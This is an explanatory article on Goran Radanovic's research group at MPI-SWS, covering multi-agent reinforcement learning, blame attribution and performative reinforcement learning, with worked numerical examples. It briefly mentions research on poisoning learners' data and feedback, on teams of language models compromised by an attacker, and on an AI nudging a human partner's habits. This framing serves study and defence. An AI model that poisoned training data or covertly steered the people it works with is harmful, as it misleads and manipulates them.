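# Goran Radanovic's research group at MPI-SWS: multi-agent learning, performative reinforcement learning and robustness

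## The group, its research programme and the basic model

Goran Radanovic (also spelled Radanović) is a computer scientist who leads the multi-agent systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany. The group works mostly on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The standard theory assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules. Radanovic and his co-authors study settings where that assumption fails, usually because other people or programs are acting, and often learning, in the same environment.

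### How the group arose

Radanovic first worked on gathering information from crowds. After degrees at the University of Zagreb, he wrote his 2016 doctoral thesis on the subject under Boi Faltings at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. If a city pays residents for air-quality readings that it cannot check, a resident who invents a number earns as much as one who takes a measurement. Radanovic's main topic in those years was peer-prediction mechanisms, which address this problem by paying each contributor according to how their report compares with other people's. The designer sets the payments so that honesty is the best choice as long as the others are honest too. Faltings and Radanovic wrote a 2017 book on the subject, *Game Theory for Data Science*, and dblp's *Goran Radanovic* lists papers on peer prediction up to 2020.

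As a postdoctoral researcher with David Parkes at Harvard, Radanovic moved towards fairness in algorithmic decisions and towards AI systems that help people. He joined MPI-SWS as a research group leader on 16 September 2019, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Goran Radanovic joins MPI-SWS*. The German Science Foundation (DFG) then accepted him into its Emmy Noether Programme, which funds an early-career researcher's independent group for six years, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Goran Radanovic receives Emmy Noether Award*. The funded project began in 2022.

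Radanovic's most frequent co-author is Adish Singla, who leads the Machine Teaching Group at MPI-SWS. The institute's *Group Members* page lists two doctoral students whom they advise together: Andi Nika, who works on reinforcement learning theory and adversarial attacks, and Jonathan Nöther, who works on secure and safe machine learning. It lists Rati Devidze, a co-author of several of the early papers, as a doctoral student in Singla's group. Stelios Triantafyllou did doctoral work on accountability under Radanovic. Debmalya Mandal, a former postdoctoral researcher at MPI-SWS who is now an assistant professor at the University of Warwick, co-authored most of the papers on environments that react to the learner. Rupak Majumdar, a scientific director of the institute, and Jiarui Gan are also recurring co-authors.

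### The funded programme

In the public abstract of the DFG project *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Radanovic divides the work in two ways. The first division separates agent design (the learning algorithms) from system design (tools around the agents that improve how they learn). The second separates robustness from accountability, both of which a trustworthy system needs. A robust system keeps working well when opponents interfere or when much is unknown, and an accountable one can give reasons for what it did. Combining the two divisions gives four lines of research.

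| | Robustness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent design** | Agents that cope with other agents, including adversaries | Agents that can explain their actions |
| **System design** | Systems that channel trusted information to learners | Systems that assign responsibility for outcomes |

Judging by the titles in dblp, the group has published most on robust agents out of the four topics. These papers cover attacks as well as defences, since a defender has to know what an attacker could do. Triantafyllou and Radanovic have published steadily on responsibility, and there are fewer papers on explanation. Many other papers study policies that alter their own environment. The scheme has no separate category for this work, but it fits under robustness if the unknowns there include an environment that reacts to the learner.

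On his own page Radanović groups these interests under "trustworthy AI" rather than AI safety or alignment, though the announcement of his arrival in 2019 mentioned value-aligned artificial intelligence. The DFG abstract calls the agenda "theoretical and algorithmic", which fits most of the group's output. A typical result is a theorem that an algorithm's loss stays below a stated bound if a partner changes slowly enough, or if no more than a certain share of the data is false. The value of such a result depends on whether the conditions hold in a given case, which the theorem does not establish. More recently the group has also run experiments on teams of large language models. In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) search automatically for team designs that stay safe after an attacker takes over some of the members.

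### A car that its driver can override

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) motivate *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a car whose autopilot a human driver can override. The example is simple enough to illustrate the field's main terms.

The simplest case involves only the autopilot. At each moment the car is in some *state*, which includes its speed, its lane and the distance to the vehicle in front. The autopilot picks an *action*, such as braking gently or changing lane. It then receives a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for safe and smooth progress, and the car moves to a new state. The new state depends partly on chance, so the model includes *transition probabilities*, which give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Together, these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers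 to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means finding a good policy.

A good policy has to look beyond the next second, because hard acceleration now can mean hard braking later. The usual way to add up rewards over time is to *discount* them. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the *return* is

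r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward today, and the return can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The *value* of a policy is its expected return. Some of the group's papers avoid discounting. Radanovic and colleagues divide time into episodes (think of separate trips) and use the average reward per step. The choice changes the formulas more than the ideas.

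Adding the driver back gives the model a second agent. The driver also acts in every state, by leaving the autopilot alone or overriding it, and what happens next depends on both actions. A model in which several agents act at once is called a *Markov game*. The agents may share one reward, as the autopilot and driver do in the 2019 paper, or have different ones. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss.

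From the autopilot's side, a Markov game with a driver of fixed habits is still an ordinary MDP. One averages over what the driver does. If the driver takes action b in state s with probability π₂(b | s), then the transition probabilities that the autopilot faces are

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

and its expected reward is the same kind of average. The driver's policy is thus a part of the autopilot's world, and when the driver learns, that world changes.

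Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car ahead slows down and the autopilot brakes gently. If the driver does not interfere, the car settles into steady following with probability 0.9. If the driver overrides and brakes hard, that probability is 0.2. A nervous new owner overrides half the time, so the autopilot faces a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A month later the same owner overrides one time in ten, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If an undisturbed manoeuvre earns a reward of 1 and an overridden one earns 0.4, the expected reward for gentle braking also rises, from 0.70 to 0.94. Only the driver's behaviour has changed, but an autopilot that learned from the first week's trips now underestimates how well gentle braking works, and it may have settled on a clumsier manoeuvre that looked better at the time.

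The driver's habits could in principle be included in the state, but the modeller would then need to know how they evolve. Radanovic and colleagues assume no particular model of this and limit only how much the driver's policy may change from one episode to the next. The Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* on learning agents calls the problem "trivial" for a driver with fixed habits and "computationally intractable" for one who adapts. The second claim is too broad, since the 2019 paper gives working algorithms for drivers who change gradually and attributes the intractability to abrupt change.

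### Measures of success and sources of data

If the world keeps moving, no single policy is optimal throughout, and the learner needs another yardstick. The common one is *regret*: the reward that an agent loses over many episodes compared with the best single fixed policy in hindsight. Write η_t(π) for the average reward that policy π would earn against the driver's behaviour in episode t, and π_t for the policy that the autopilot used. Over T episodes the regret is

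R(T) = max_π Σ_t [η_t(π) − η_t(π_t)].

If the best fixed policy would have earned 80 over a hundred trips and the autopilot earned 74, the regret is 6, or 0.06 per trip. If regret has grown only to 60 after ten thousand trips, the loss per trip has fallen to 0.006. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as in this example, and call them "no-regret".

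Radanovic and colleagues acknowledge that regret is less informative when the partner is adapting to the learner. The comparison substitutes a different autopilot but keeps the driver's actual behaviour fixed, although the driver might have behaved differently with that autopilot. A steadier one, for example, could have won the driver's trust in a week. They need a further condition on the game before low regret implies a good joint result.

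A second tool describes where a policy takes the agent. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it visits each state and takes each action there. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies these numbers by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1, which lets one read them as shares of (discounted) time:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_h γ^h · Pr(state s and action a at step h).

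The value of the policy is then the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. If γ is again 0.9 and a policy spends 70% of its discounted time in situations that earn 1 and 30% in situations that earn 0.4, its average reward is 0.82 and its value is 8.2. A policy's value is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because an early action affects every later state, but it is linear in the occupancy measure. Researchers can therefore search over occupancy measures with linear and convex optimisation, then recover the policy from how the time spent in each state divides among the actions.

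So far the autopilot has learned by driving, which is too dangerous or too slow in many applications. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, with no new interaction. For example, a manufacturer might have a million logged trips but no permission to experiment. Success then depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If nobody in the logs ever merged onto a motorway in heavy rain, there is no way to tell from them whether a policy that does so is any good, and a larger log with the same gap does not help. Theorists often express coverage as a ratio. If a good policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up only 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. Guarantees weaken as the ratio grows.

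The reward may also be missing. Few people can write a formula for a comfortable ride, but most passengers can watch two recorded merges and say which they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. The usual method fits a reward function to those judgements and then trains the policy to earn that reward. A more direct variant trains the policy on the judgements without fitting a reward function first. AI companies use both to train language models. Like trip logs, the judgements come from other people, and some may be false.

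### What makes the world change

The group studies three sources of change, and the same car can encounter all of them. One is the driver, a *partner*. This is an identifiable agent with roughly the same goal as the car, and its habits change as the two get used to each other. When such a pair does badly, there is also the question of which of them was responsible.

The *environment's response to a deployed policy* is more diffuse than a partner's. If a hundred thousand cars use the same autopilot, other motorists learn that these cars always yield and cut in front of them, and the routes that the software favours fill up. Mandal gives traffic routing as an example, along with recommendation systems that change their users' tastes. Each policy π produces its own MDP, with its own rewards and transition probabilities, so a policy that was optimal for the traffic before its deployment may be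 a poor choice for the traffic it creates. The distinction between this case and that of a partner is not sharp, because the motorists are also agents who adapt, but here the learner observes only their combined effect.

An *adversary* changes things on purpose, for example by altering the trip logs, submitting false judgements about which merge was better, or tampering with the rewards while the autopilot is still learning. Researchers call this deliberate corruption *poisoning*, but the mathematics does not depend on the motive. In the Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* on steering policies, the group considers an AI system that nudges a human partner into better habits by making certain actions less rewarding, and observes that in machine-learning terms this is an adversarial attack on the human.

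## Helping a partner who changes, and explaining a team's failure

### Two agents who disagree about the world

A driver may override a good autopilot because they misjudge the risks. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), which Radanovic co-wrote with Dimitrakakis, Parkes and others, models this problem. In a multi-view decision process, two agents share a reward but disagree about the transition probabilities. The autopilot knows both the correct probabilities and the ones the driver believes. It commits to a policy, and the driver then chooses the policy that would be the best response if the driver's beliefs were true. This leader-and-follower arrangement is called a Stackelberg game. The autopilot influences the driver only through how it drives and does not change the driver's rewards.

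Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip is worth 10 in the fast lane, 9 in the middle lane and 7 in the slow lane. The driver overestimates the chance of an accident and believes the values are 5, 6.8 and 7. The effort of overriding the autopilot subtracts 0.5. If the autopilot takes the fast lane, the driver overrides it and moves to the slow lane, and the pair gets 6.5. An autopilot with the same wrong estimates as the driver would have chosen the slow lane, for 7, so making only the autopilot more accurate has left the pair worse off. The autopilot's best choice is the middle lane. The driver expects to gain only 0.2 by overriding it there, which is less than the effort, so the driver doesn't override and the pair gets 9.

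Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in two simulations, each with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. In one, set on a multi-lane highway, the human overestimated the probability of an accident (by a factor of 25 in the runs that varied the penalty for overriding the AI). In the other, the human and the AI had to find food on a 5 × 5 grid while maintaining a shelter that could collapse. In both, an AI that planned around the human's mistaken beliefs did considerably better than a naive AI, which assumed that the human agreed with it. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI did worse than an AI that adopted the human's mistakes. Larger penalties discouraged overriding and brought results closer to the optimum, except where both agents acted on the mistaken model.

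The theory is less informative than the simulations. If D is the largest total difference between the two agents' transition probabilities in any situation, the naive AI loses at most 2γD/(1 − γ)² compared with the best joint policy. At γ = 0.95 this is 760D, but with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.026. Computing the best commitment is NP-hard, because the driver's current choice depends on what the autopilot has committed to do later. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last step and solves a linear program for each action the driver might take. In the published NIPS reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), one referee objected that this method is approximate with no guarantee of quality, and called the experiments "cursory".

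The AI must also know what the human believes, though perhaps not exactly. In experiments in a related preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an AI with inaccurate beliefs about the human's model could still be a useful helper.

### Learning with a partner whose habits drift

The 2017 model describes a driver who has finished adapting, but in the 2019 paper by Radanovic and colleagues the driver is still changing. The two agents play T episodes of M steps each. At the start of an episode, each agent commits to a policy without knowing the other's. At the end, each observes the policy the other used and may revise its own.

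The paper measures the partner's largest change between consecutive episodes as

ρ₂ = max over t and s of Σ_b |π₂,ₜ(b | s) − π₂,ₜ₋₁(b | s)|.

A driver who overrides 50% of the time on one trip and 45% on the next has changed by 0.05 on each of two actions, or 0.1 in total. A complete reversal would count as 2. The theory requires ρ₂ to be of order T^(−α) for some α > 0. Ignoring constants, α = 1 allows a change of 0.001 per episode over 1,000 episodes, which adds up to at most half a reversal. Over the same number of episodes, α = 1/3 allows a change of 0.1 per episode, enough for fifty complete reversals.

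Because ρ₂ is a maximum, one large change is enough to violate the condition. It may therefore fail in the paper's own motivating example, where a driver changes at first and then settles down after getting used to the autopilot.

Both of the paper's algorithms build on an older method that keeps a score, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. The Q-value is the extra reward, relative to the average, from taking that action and then following the current policy. After each episode, the helper computes new Q-values against the partner's observed policy and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest total Q-values. It counts the latest episode twice, on the guess that the next one will be similar, and a regularising term keeps its policy from changing too fast. Old Q-values reflect an earlier version of the partner, so the helper has to forget them.

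*Experts with periodic restarts* divides the run into segments of Γ episodes. At the start of each new segment, the helper discards what it has learned and may change its behaviour abruptly, and a human partner could react badly to the change.

*Experts with double recency bias* avoids the jump. In each episode it computes Γ policies, one from the last episode alone, one from the last two, and so on up to the last Γ, and plays their average. This amounts to running Γ restarting learners on staggered schedules, so only one restarts in any episode. With Γ = 100, a restart can move the helper's policy by at most 0.02 on the scale above, instead of 2. The algorithm has the same order of regret as the restarting version, but the constants in its bound are twice as large.

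For both algorithms the regret bound has the form

R(T) ≤ A · T · Γ^(−3/4) + B · ρ₂ · T · Γ,

where A and B do not depend on the number of episodes. A longer memory gives the helper more to learn from, which shrinks the first term, but it also includes more outdated behaviour, which increases the second. Setting Γ to T^(4α/7) balances the two, and regret is then of order T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4). The floor of 1/4 applies once α reaches 7/4. For 10,000 episodes, again without constants, the bound works out as follows.

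| | α = 1 | α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of regret | T^(4/7) | T^(6/7) |
| Memory Γ, in episodes | about 193 | about 6 |
| Regret bound | about 193 | about 2,680 |
| Regret per episode | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Extra episodes needed to halve regret per episode | 5 times as many | 128 times as many |

The constants in the regret bounds grow with up to the sixth power of the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current one. If the mixing time is 10 and α = 1, that factor alone keeps the bound above the trivial one (a regret of T) until about 10¹⁴ episodes. The algorithms may do far better than their bounds, but the paper has no experiments to test this.

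### From low regret to a good joint result

Low regret alone does not guarantee a good joint result. The further condition that Radanovic and colleagues use is *smoothness*, which they borrow from game theory. Write η(π₁, π₂) for the pair's average reward and OPT for its highest possible value, which the pair reaches with the policies π₁* and π₂*. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every π₁ and π₂,

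η(π₁*, π₂) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · η(π₁, π₂).

In other words, the helper's half of the ideal plan must still be worth something when the partner does not play the other half. The guarantee takes two steps. Let V be the average reward over the run. Since regret is low, V is at least what π₁* would have earned, minus R(T)/T. By smoothness, π₁* would have earned at least λ · OPT − μV. Putting these together and solving for V gives

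V ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · OPT − R(T)/((1 + μ)T),

apart from a correction that vanishes as episodes get longer. If λ and μ are both 1, the pair gets at least half of the optimum in the long run. If λ = 1 and μ = 0, it gets all of it.

The guaranteed share of the optimum depends on how much damage the partner can do. In games where the reward depends only on the state and the helper has at least as much influence as the partner, the paper derives λ and μ from the two agents' influence. If the partner can reduce the pair's reward by at most a quarter of the optimum, for instance, the guaranteed share is three quarters. But a driver who can override everything can determine the outcome whatever the autopilot does, so λ/(1 + μ) can be no larger than the share of the optimum that the worst possible driver would obtain alone. For the car, the guarantee may therefore be close to zero unless one can rule out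 very bad driving.

The condition that α is above 0 also matters. Radanovic and colleagues show that if the partner may change by a fixed amount in every episode (α = 0), an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would also solve *online agnostic parity learning*, a noisy version of the problem of finding which hidden set of bits determines whether a label is odd or even. Computer scientists widely believe this problem is intractable. In the proof, the partner does nothing most of the time, but its rare actions present the helper with an entirely new maze in each episode. This partner is a worst case, and people with ordinary habits could be much easier to learn with.

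Two further assumptions limit the use of these algorithms. The helper knows the transition probabilities and rewards from the start, and after each episode it sees the partner's whole policy, including what the partner would have done in states that never came up. The authors justify the second assumption by supposing that each episode is long enough to reveal the policy, but a single car trip is too short for that. They leave to future work the case where the helper has only a noisy estimate of the policy. The group's 2021 work on blame allows for policies that are only partly known, but it assesses a team's existing policies and does not provide a learning algorithm for the helper.

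### Dividing the blame for poor performance

Regret does not show which member of a team is responsible for a poor result. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), treat this as the problem of dividing up a shortfall Δ, the difference between the return of the best joint policy and the return that the team achieved. For any group of agents S, Δ_S is what the group could have gained by switching to its best policies while the others carried on as before. A method for attributing blame uses these quantities to give each agent a score. The authors consider several properties that a fair method might have, including these:

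- *Validity*: the scores add up to no more than Δ. Under the stricter property of *efficiency*, they add up to exactly Δ.
- *Rationality*: no group receives more blame than the amount Δ_S that it could have gained.
- *Symmetry*: agents who contribute equally to the shortfall receive equal blame.
- *Invariance*: an agent who contributes nothing to it receives none.
- *Performance monotonicity*: an agent's blame does not rise when it switches to a policy that improves the team's return, with the other policies fixed.
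- *Blackstone consistency*: an agent does not receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure what policies the agents followed. The name comes from the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

No method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. The best-known candidate, the *Shapley value*, gives up the last of these. To compute it, one lets the agents correct their policies one after another and records how much the team gains as each one joins. An agent's score is its average gain over all possible orders. If v(S) is the gain of group S and there are n agents, agent j receives

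φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups that do not contain j.

In one of the paper's test environments, a team of four agents succeeds only if at least m of them choose a certain action. None of them chooses it. The methods' definitions imply the following totals of blame, as a percentage of the actual shortfall.

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
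|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution (what each agent could have gained alone) | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Banzhaf index (like Shapley, but with equal weight on every group) | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

Marginal contribution assigns no blame when success needs two agents, since neither could have achieved it alone. *Average participation*, the paper's new method, takes what each group could have gained, splits it equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group, and averages over all groups. It never assigns too much blame in total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves part of the shortfall unexplained when success requires close coordination.

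The Shapley value can discourage good behaviour, even though it looks best in the table. With two agents, half of an agent's Shapley blame depends on how well its policy would do alongside an ideal partner. An agent may therefore receive more blame for adapting to its real partner's mistakes. Triantafyllou and colleagues showed this in a grid world where one agent moved and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. When the second agent had a correct model of the first, its average-participation blame was at its lowest, but its Shapley blame was not.

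When the agents' policies are uncertain, one can avoid blaming agents too much by giving each the lowest blame score that any plausible set of policies would imply. But the total blame assigned then shrinks as uncertainty grows. The group concludes that no method is best for every purpose.

### Tracing one failure through agents and environment

These scores concern average performance, but after an accident, investigators usually want to know about one decision in one episode. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) starts from the *total counterfactual effect* of an action, which is how much the outcome would have differed on average if the agent had acted otherwise and everything else had followed from that change.

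Their main example comes from a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician may override it. In one simulated case, the treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation. That change would have affected the patient directly, but also the later decisions of both the AI and the clinician. The researchers separate these effects with an intermediate scenario, in which the patient still gets mechanical ventilation at step 10 but both agents then act as they would have after vasopressors. The probability of success in this scenario is 0.374, which is the *total agent-specific effect*, the part that passes through the agents. The remaining 0.446 passes through the patient's condition.

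The paper's split always adds up to the total because it goes from the actual outcome to the full counterfactual in two steps. Changing the treatment while holding all later decisions at what they actually were might seem a more natural way to measure the second part, but that figure and the agents' part may not add up to the total, because the two can interact. For example, a new drug might help only if the later treatment suits it. The order of the steps is a choice, and starting with the environment would give a different split that also adds up.

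The next stage divides the agents' part by Shapley value, which averages how much each agent adds to the effect when it responds to the changed action instead of repeating what it did. Suppose the effect is 0.2 if only the AI responds, 0.1 if only the clinician does, and 0.4 if both do. The AI adds 0.2 if the clinician doesn't respond and 0.3 if the clinician does, so its share is the average, 0.25. The clinician's share is 0.15. In the sepsis case, the AI's responses account for about 27% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen how the AI would respond might bear only 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

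The method divides the environment's part among the patient's later states. Each state's share depends on how much knowing what would have happened at that state would reduce uncertainty about the environment's part. In the example, nearly all of it goes to the patient's condition at step 13.

The grid-world test used a language model, Llama 2, as a planner that instructed two trained agents, each of which had to fetch and deliver an object. In the original run both delivered pink objects, and the team's total reward was 183.2. The researchers then forced the second agent to disobey and pick up a green object. Delivering green gives a smaller reward (150 instead of 180), but the penalties on the way were lower, and in one sampled replay the team's total rose to 199.0. The method assigned the whole agent-specific part of this effect to the second agent, since the first agent's behaviour had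 not changed. The planner did respond, by sending the second agent to the green destination, but it received a score of zero because it cannot act on the environment itself. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, the total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the second agent's response. The scores therefore show whose actions carry an effect, not who is at fault, since an agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction would get the full score.

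For the larger sepsis test, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Adding the separate effects of the AI and the clinician gave a sum that differed from the agents' total effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley scores always matched it. The clinician's share fell as their trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when they never overrode it. This expected result is a useful check on the method, but it does not show that the scores would help a hospital investigate a real case.

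All these figures depend on assumptions about chance. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient dies after receiving the first. We cannot tell from the data whether the second would have worked. Perhaps the same patients respond to both, or each treatment cures exactly the patients the other does not. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the random factors behind different events are independent and satisfy *noise monotonicity*. This means that the possible outcomes can be ranked so that, whatever the agents do, a higher value of a random factor never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. In the example, it implies that the second treatment would have failed too. Every MDP is compatible with some model of this kind, so observed frequencies cannot refute the assumption.

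The grid world satisfies noise monotonicity by design. The researchers did not know the sepsis simulator's true causal model, so they repeated the analysis with five other random rankings of the outcomes and reached similar conclusions. They acknowledge that such causal assumptions often fail in practice and propose computing upper and lower bounds on each effect instead, although the agents' shares might then not add up to the total.

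## Reinforcement learning when the policy changes its environment

Driver-assistance software can observe its one driver, but a video recommendation service has millions of users, too many to model as separate agents. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) instead treats the users' combined reaction as part of the MDP that a policy produces, so it needs no assumptions about what the users want or how they reason.

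The idea comes from *performative prediction*, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classifiers whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. A traffic forecast, for example, changes the routes drivers choose. Reinforcement learning adds two complications. When transition probabilities change, so does the set of occupancy measures that policies can achieve. The learner also observes the new environment only through the policy it has deployed, so it learns little about the parts that policy avoids.

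For the video service, the state might be what a user has watched recently, the action the next recommendation, and the reward whether the user watches it. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier findings that recommender systems change who uses a platform and how people behave on it. A policy trained on last year's logs is therefore fitted to a group of users, and to behavior, that last year's policy helped to shape.

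### Stable and optimal policies

V(π; π′) denotes the return of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π_S is *performatively stable* if it maximises V(π; π_S) over all π. Once it is in place and the users have reacted, retraining on their new behaviour gives no reason to change it. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it maximises V(π; π), where the environment changes with the policy.

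The two can differ even with a single state. The paper's example has two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − κθ for a and 1/2 + κθ for b. One could think of a as a comedy and b as a documentary. The more comedies the service shows, the more users tire of them and the more they enjoy a documentary. With κ = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows.

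| Probability of a (θ) | a pays | b pays | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.00 |

Whenever θ is above 0, b has a higher reward than a, so a learner that treats the rewards as fixed will stop choosing a. The only stable policy is therefore θ = 0, which yields 5.0. The optimal policy is θ = 0.25, which yields 5.25 because the occasional comedy makes the documentaries more welcome. This policy is not stable, and a company that retrained it on fresh data in the usual way would undo it. The autopilot that kept to the middle lane so that its driver would not override it had the same problem, because retraining it on trips without overrides would make the fast lane look safe.

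### Repeated retraining

Many companies already retrain their models on new data from time to time. Mandal and colleagues study when this settles down. In each round:

1. The learner deploys its current policy, which has occupancy measure d_t.
2. The environment responds with new rewards r_t and transition probabilities P_t.
3. The learner finds the occupancy measure d that maximises Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖², among those that are possible under P_t.
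4. It converts d into a policy and deploys that.

The entries of the occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9, because the measure is not multiplied by 1 − γ here. The term with λ is a *regulariser*. It penalises concentrating on a few states and actions, which keeps a small change in the rewards from causing a large change in the policy.

In the one-state example, step 3 changes a probability θ to 1/2 − 0.02θ/λ, or to 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.04, a learner that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.5, then 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and converges to 1/3. With any positive λ of 0.02 or less, it alternates between 0 and 0.5 for ever. As λ grows, the policy approaches an even split whatever the payoffs are. Regularisation also changes where the process ends up. The return at θ = 1/3 happens to be 5.22, which is better than that of the truly stable policy, but a learner without the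 regulariser would move away from θ = 1/3.

The theorem requires that the environment respond smoothly. For any two occupancy measures d and d′, the rewards may differ by at most ε_r‖d − d′‖ and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p‖d − d′‖. This guarantees that a stable occupancy measure exists, but not that retraining converges to it. The proof establishes convergence by showing that each round shrinks the learner's distance to the stable point by a fixed factor.

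The natural way to show this is to compare the solutions of step 3 in two slightly different environments. In performative prediction, the set of models to choose from is the same in both, but in reinforcement learning an occupancy measure that is possible under one set of transition probabilities may be impossible under another. Mandal and colleagues therefore turn to the *dual* problem, which replaces the constraints with one variable per state. These variables can take any values, so the transition probabilities affect only the function to be minimised and not the set of candidates. That function is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount), so a small change in the environment changes the best values of the variables only a little. The proof then uses the quadratic form of the regulariser to show the same for the best occupancy measure.

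### How much regularisation the theory requires

With S states, the theorem guarantees convergence if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

If λ is twice this threshold, the distance to the stable point at least halves in each round, and with γ = 0.9 the theorem guarantees a distance below 0.01 after 31 rounds.

The difficulty is the size of the threshold. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the environment is only mildly reactive, since two occupancy measures are never more than about 14 apart and the whole table of rewards can therefore shift by at most 0.14. Then S^(3/2) is 31.6, the bracket is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, and 12 × 31.6 × 0.52 is about 197. Dividing by 0.1⁴ gives a λ of about 2 million. The highest possible return is only 10, but with four actions the penalty is at least 2.4 million even for the most evenly spread policy, so the learner in effect minimises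 the penalty and ignores the reward.

Mandal and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is approximately stable for the original problem without the regulariser. Its return is within λ/(2(1 − γ)²) of the best possible in the environment it produces. In the example, this margin is about 100 million, although the return cannot exceed 10. Both sensitivities would have to be below about one in a billion for the guarantee to be informative. A similar result bounds the policy's distance from the optimal policy. Both bounds go to zero as the environment stops reacting, as they should, but this is of little use for a real recommender system.

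The threshold is far from tight, however. In the one-state example, ε_r is 0.02 and ε_p is 0, so the theorem requires a λ above 4,800, although any λ above 0.02 is enough.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this. In a grid world, a learner chose the direction in which an actor moved, and a group of followers could override that choice by majority. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 or −0.02 for most steps, and −0.5 for the worst cells. The followers saw a grid with some cells changed at random, so some of their interventions were harmful. A parameter β set how sharply they reacted to the learner's policy. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining converged when the reaction was smooth enough but not at β = 200. With β fixed at 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster.

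Even with ten states, λ = 1 would meet the theorem's condition only if both sensitivities were below about five in a billion. Retraining can thus work with far less regularisation than the proof requires, although the theory doesn't predict how much is enough. The experiments mainly measured how far the occupancy measure moved between rounds, which shows when retraining settles but not how much reward is lost compared with the optimal policy.

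Mandal and colleagues also analyse two more practical versions. In one, the learner takes a single gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem. In the other, it has only a limited number of recorded trajectories from its current policy, so every round is an offline learning problem that needs data with good coverage. In the grid world, more trajectories brought the learner closer to the stable point.

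### Environments that change gradually

The 2023 model assumes that users have fully reacted by the time the learner retrains, but in practice people take time to change their habits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this delay by making the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. If the policy stays the same, the environment converges to a limit, and a policy is stable if it is optimal in the limit it produces.

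Rank and colleagues compare three methods that differ in how long they wait before retraining and which data they use. *Repeated retraining* updates the policy every round. *Delayed repeated retraining* keeps each policy in place for k rounds and then learns from the last round only, when the environment is closest to its limit. Their new method, *mixed delayed repeated retraining*, also waits k rounds but learns from all of them, giving more weight to recent data by taking v times as many samples from each round as from the one before.

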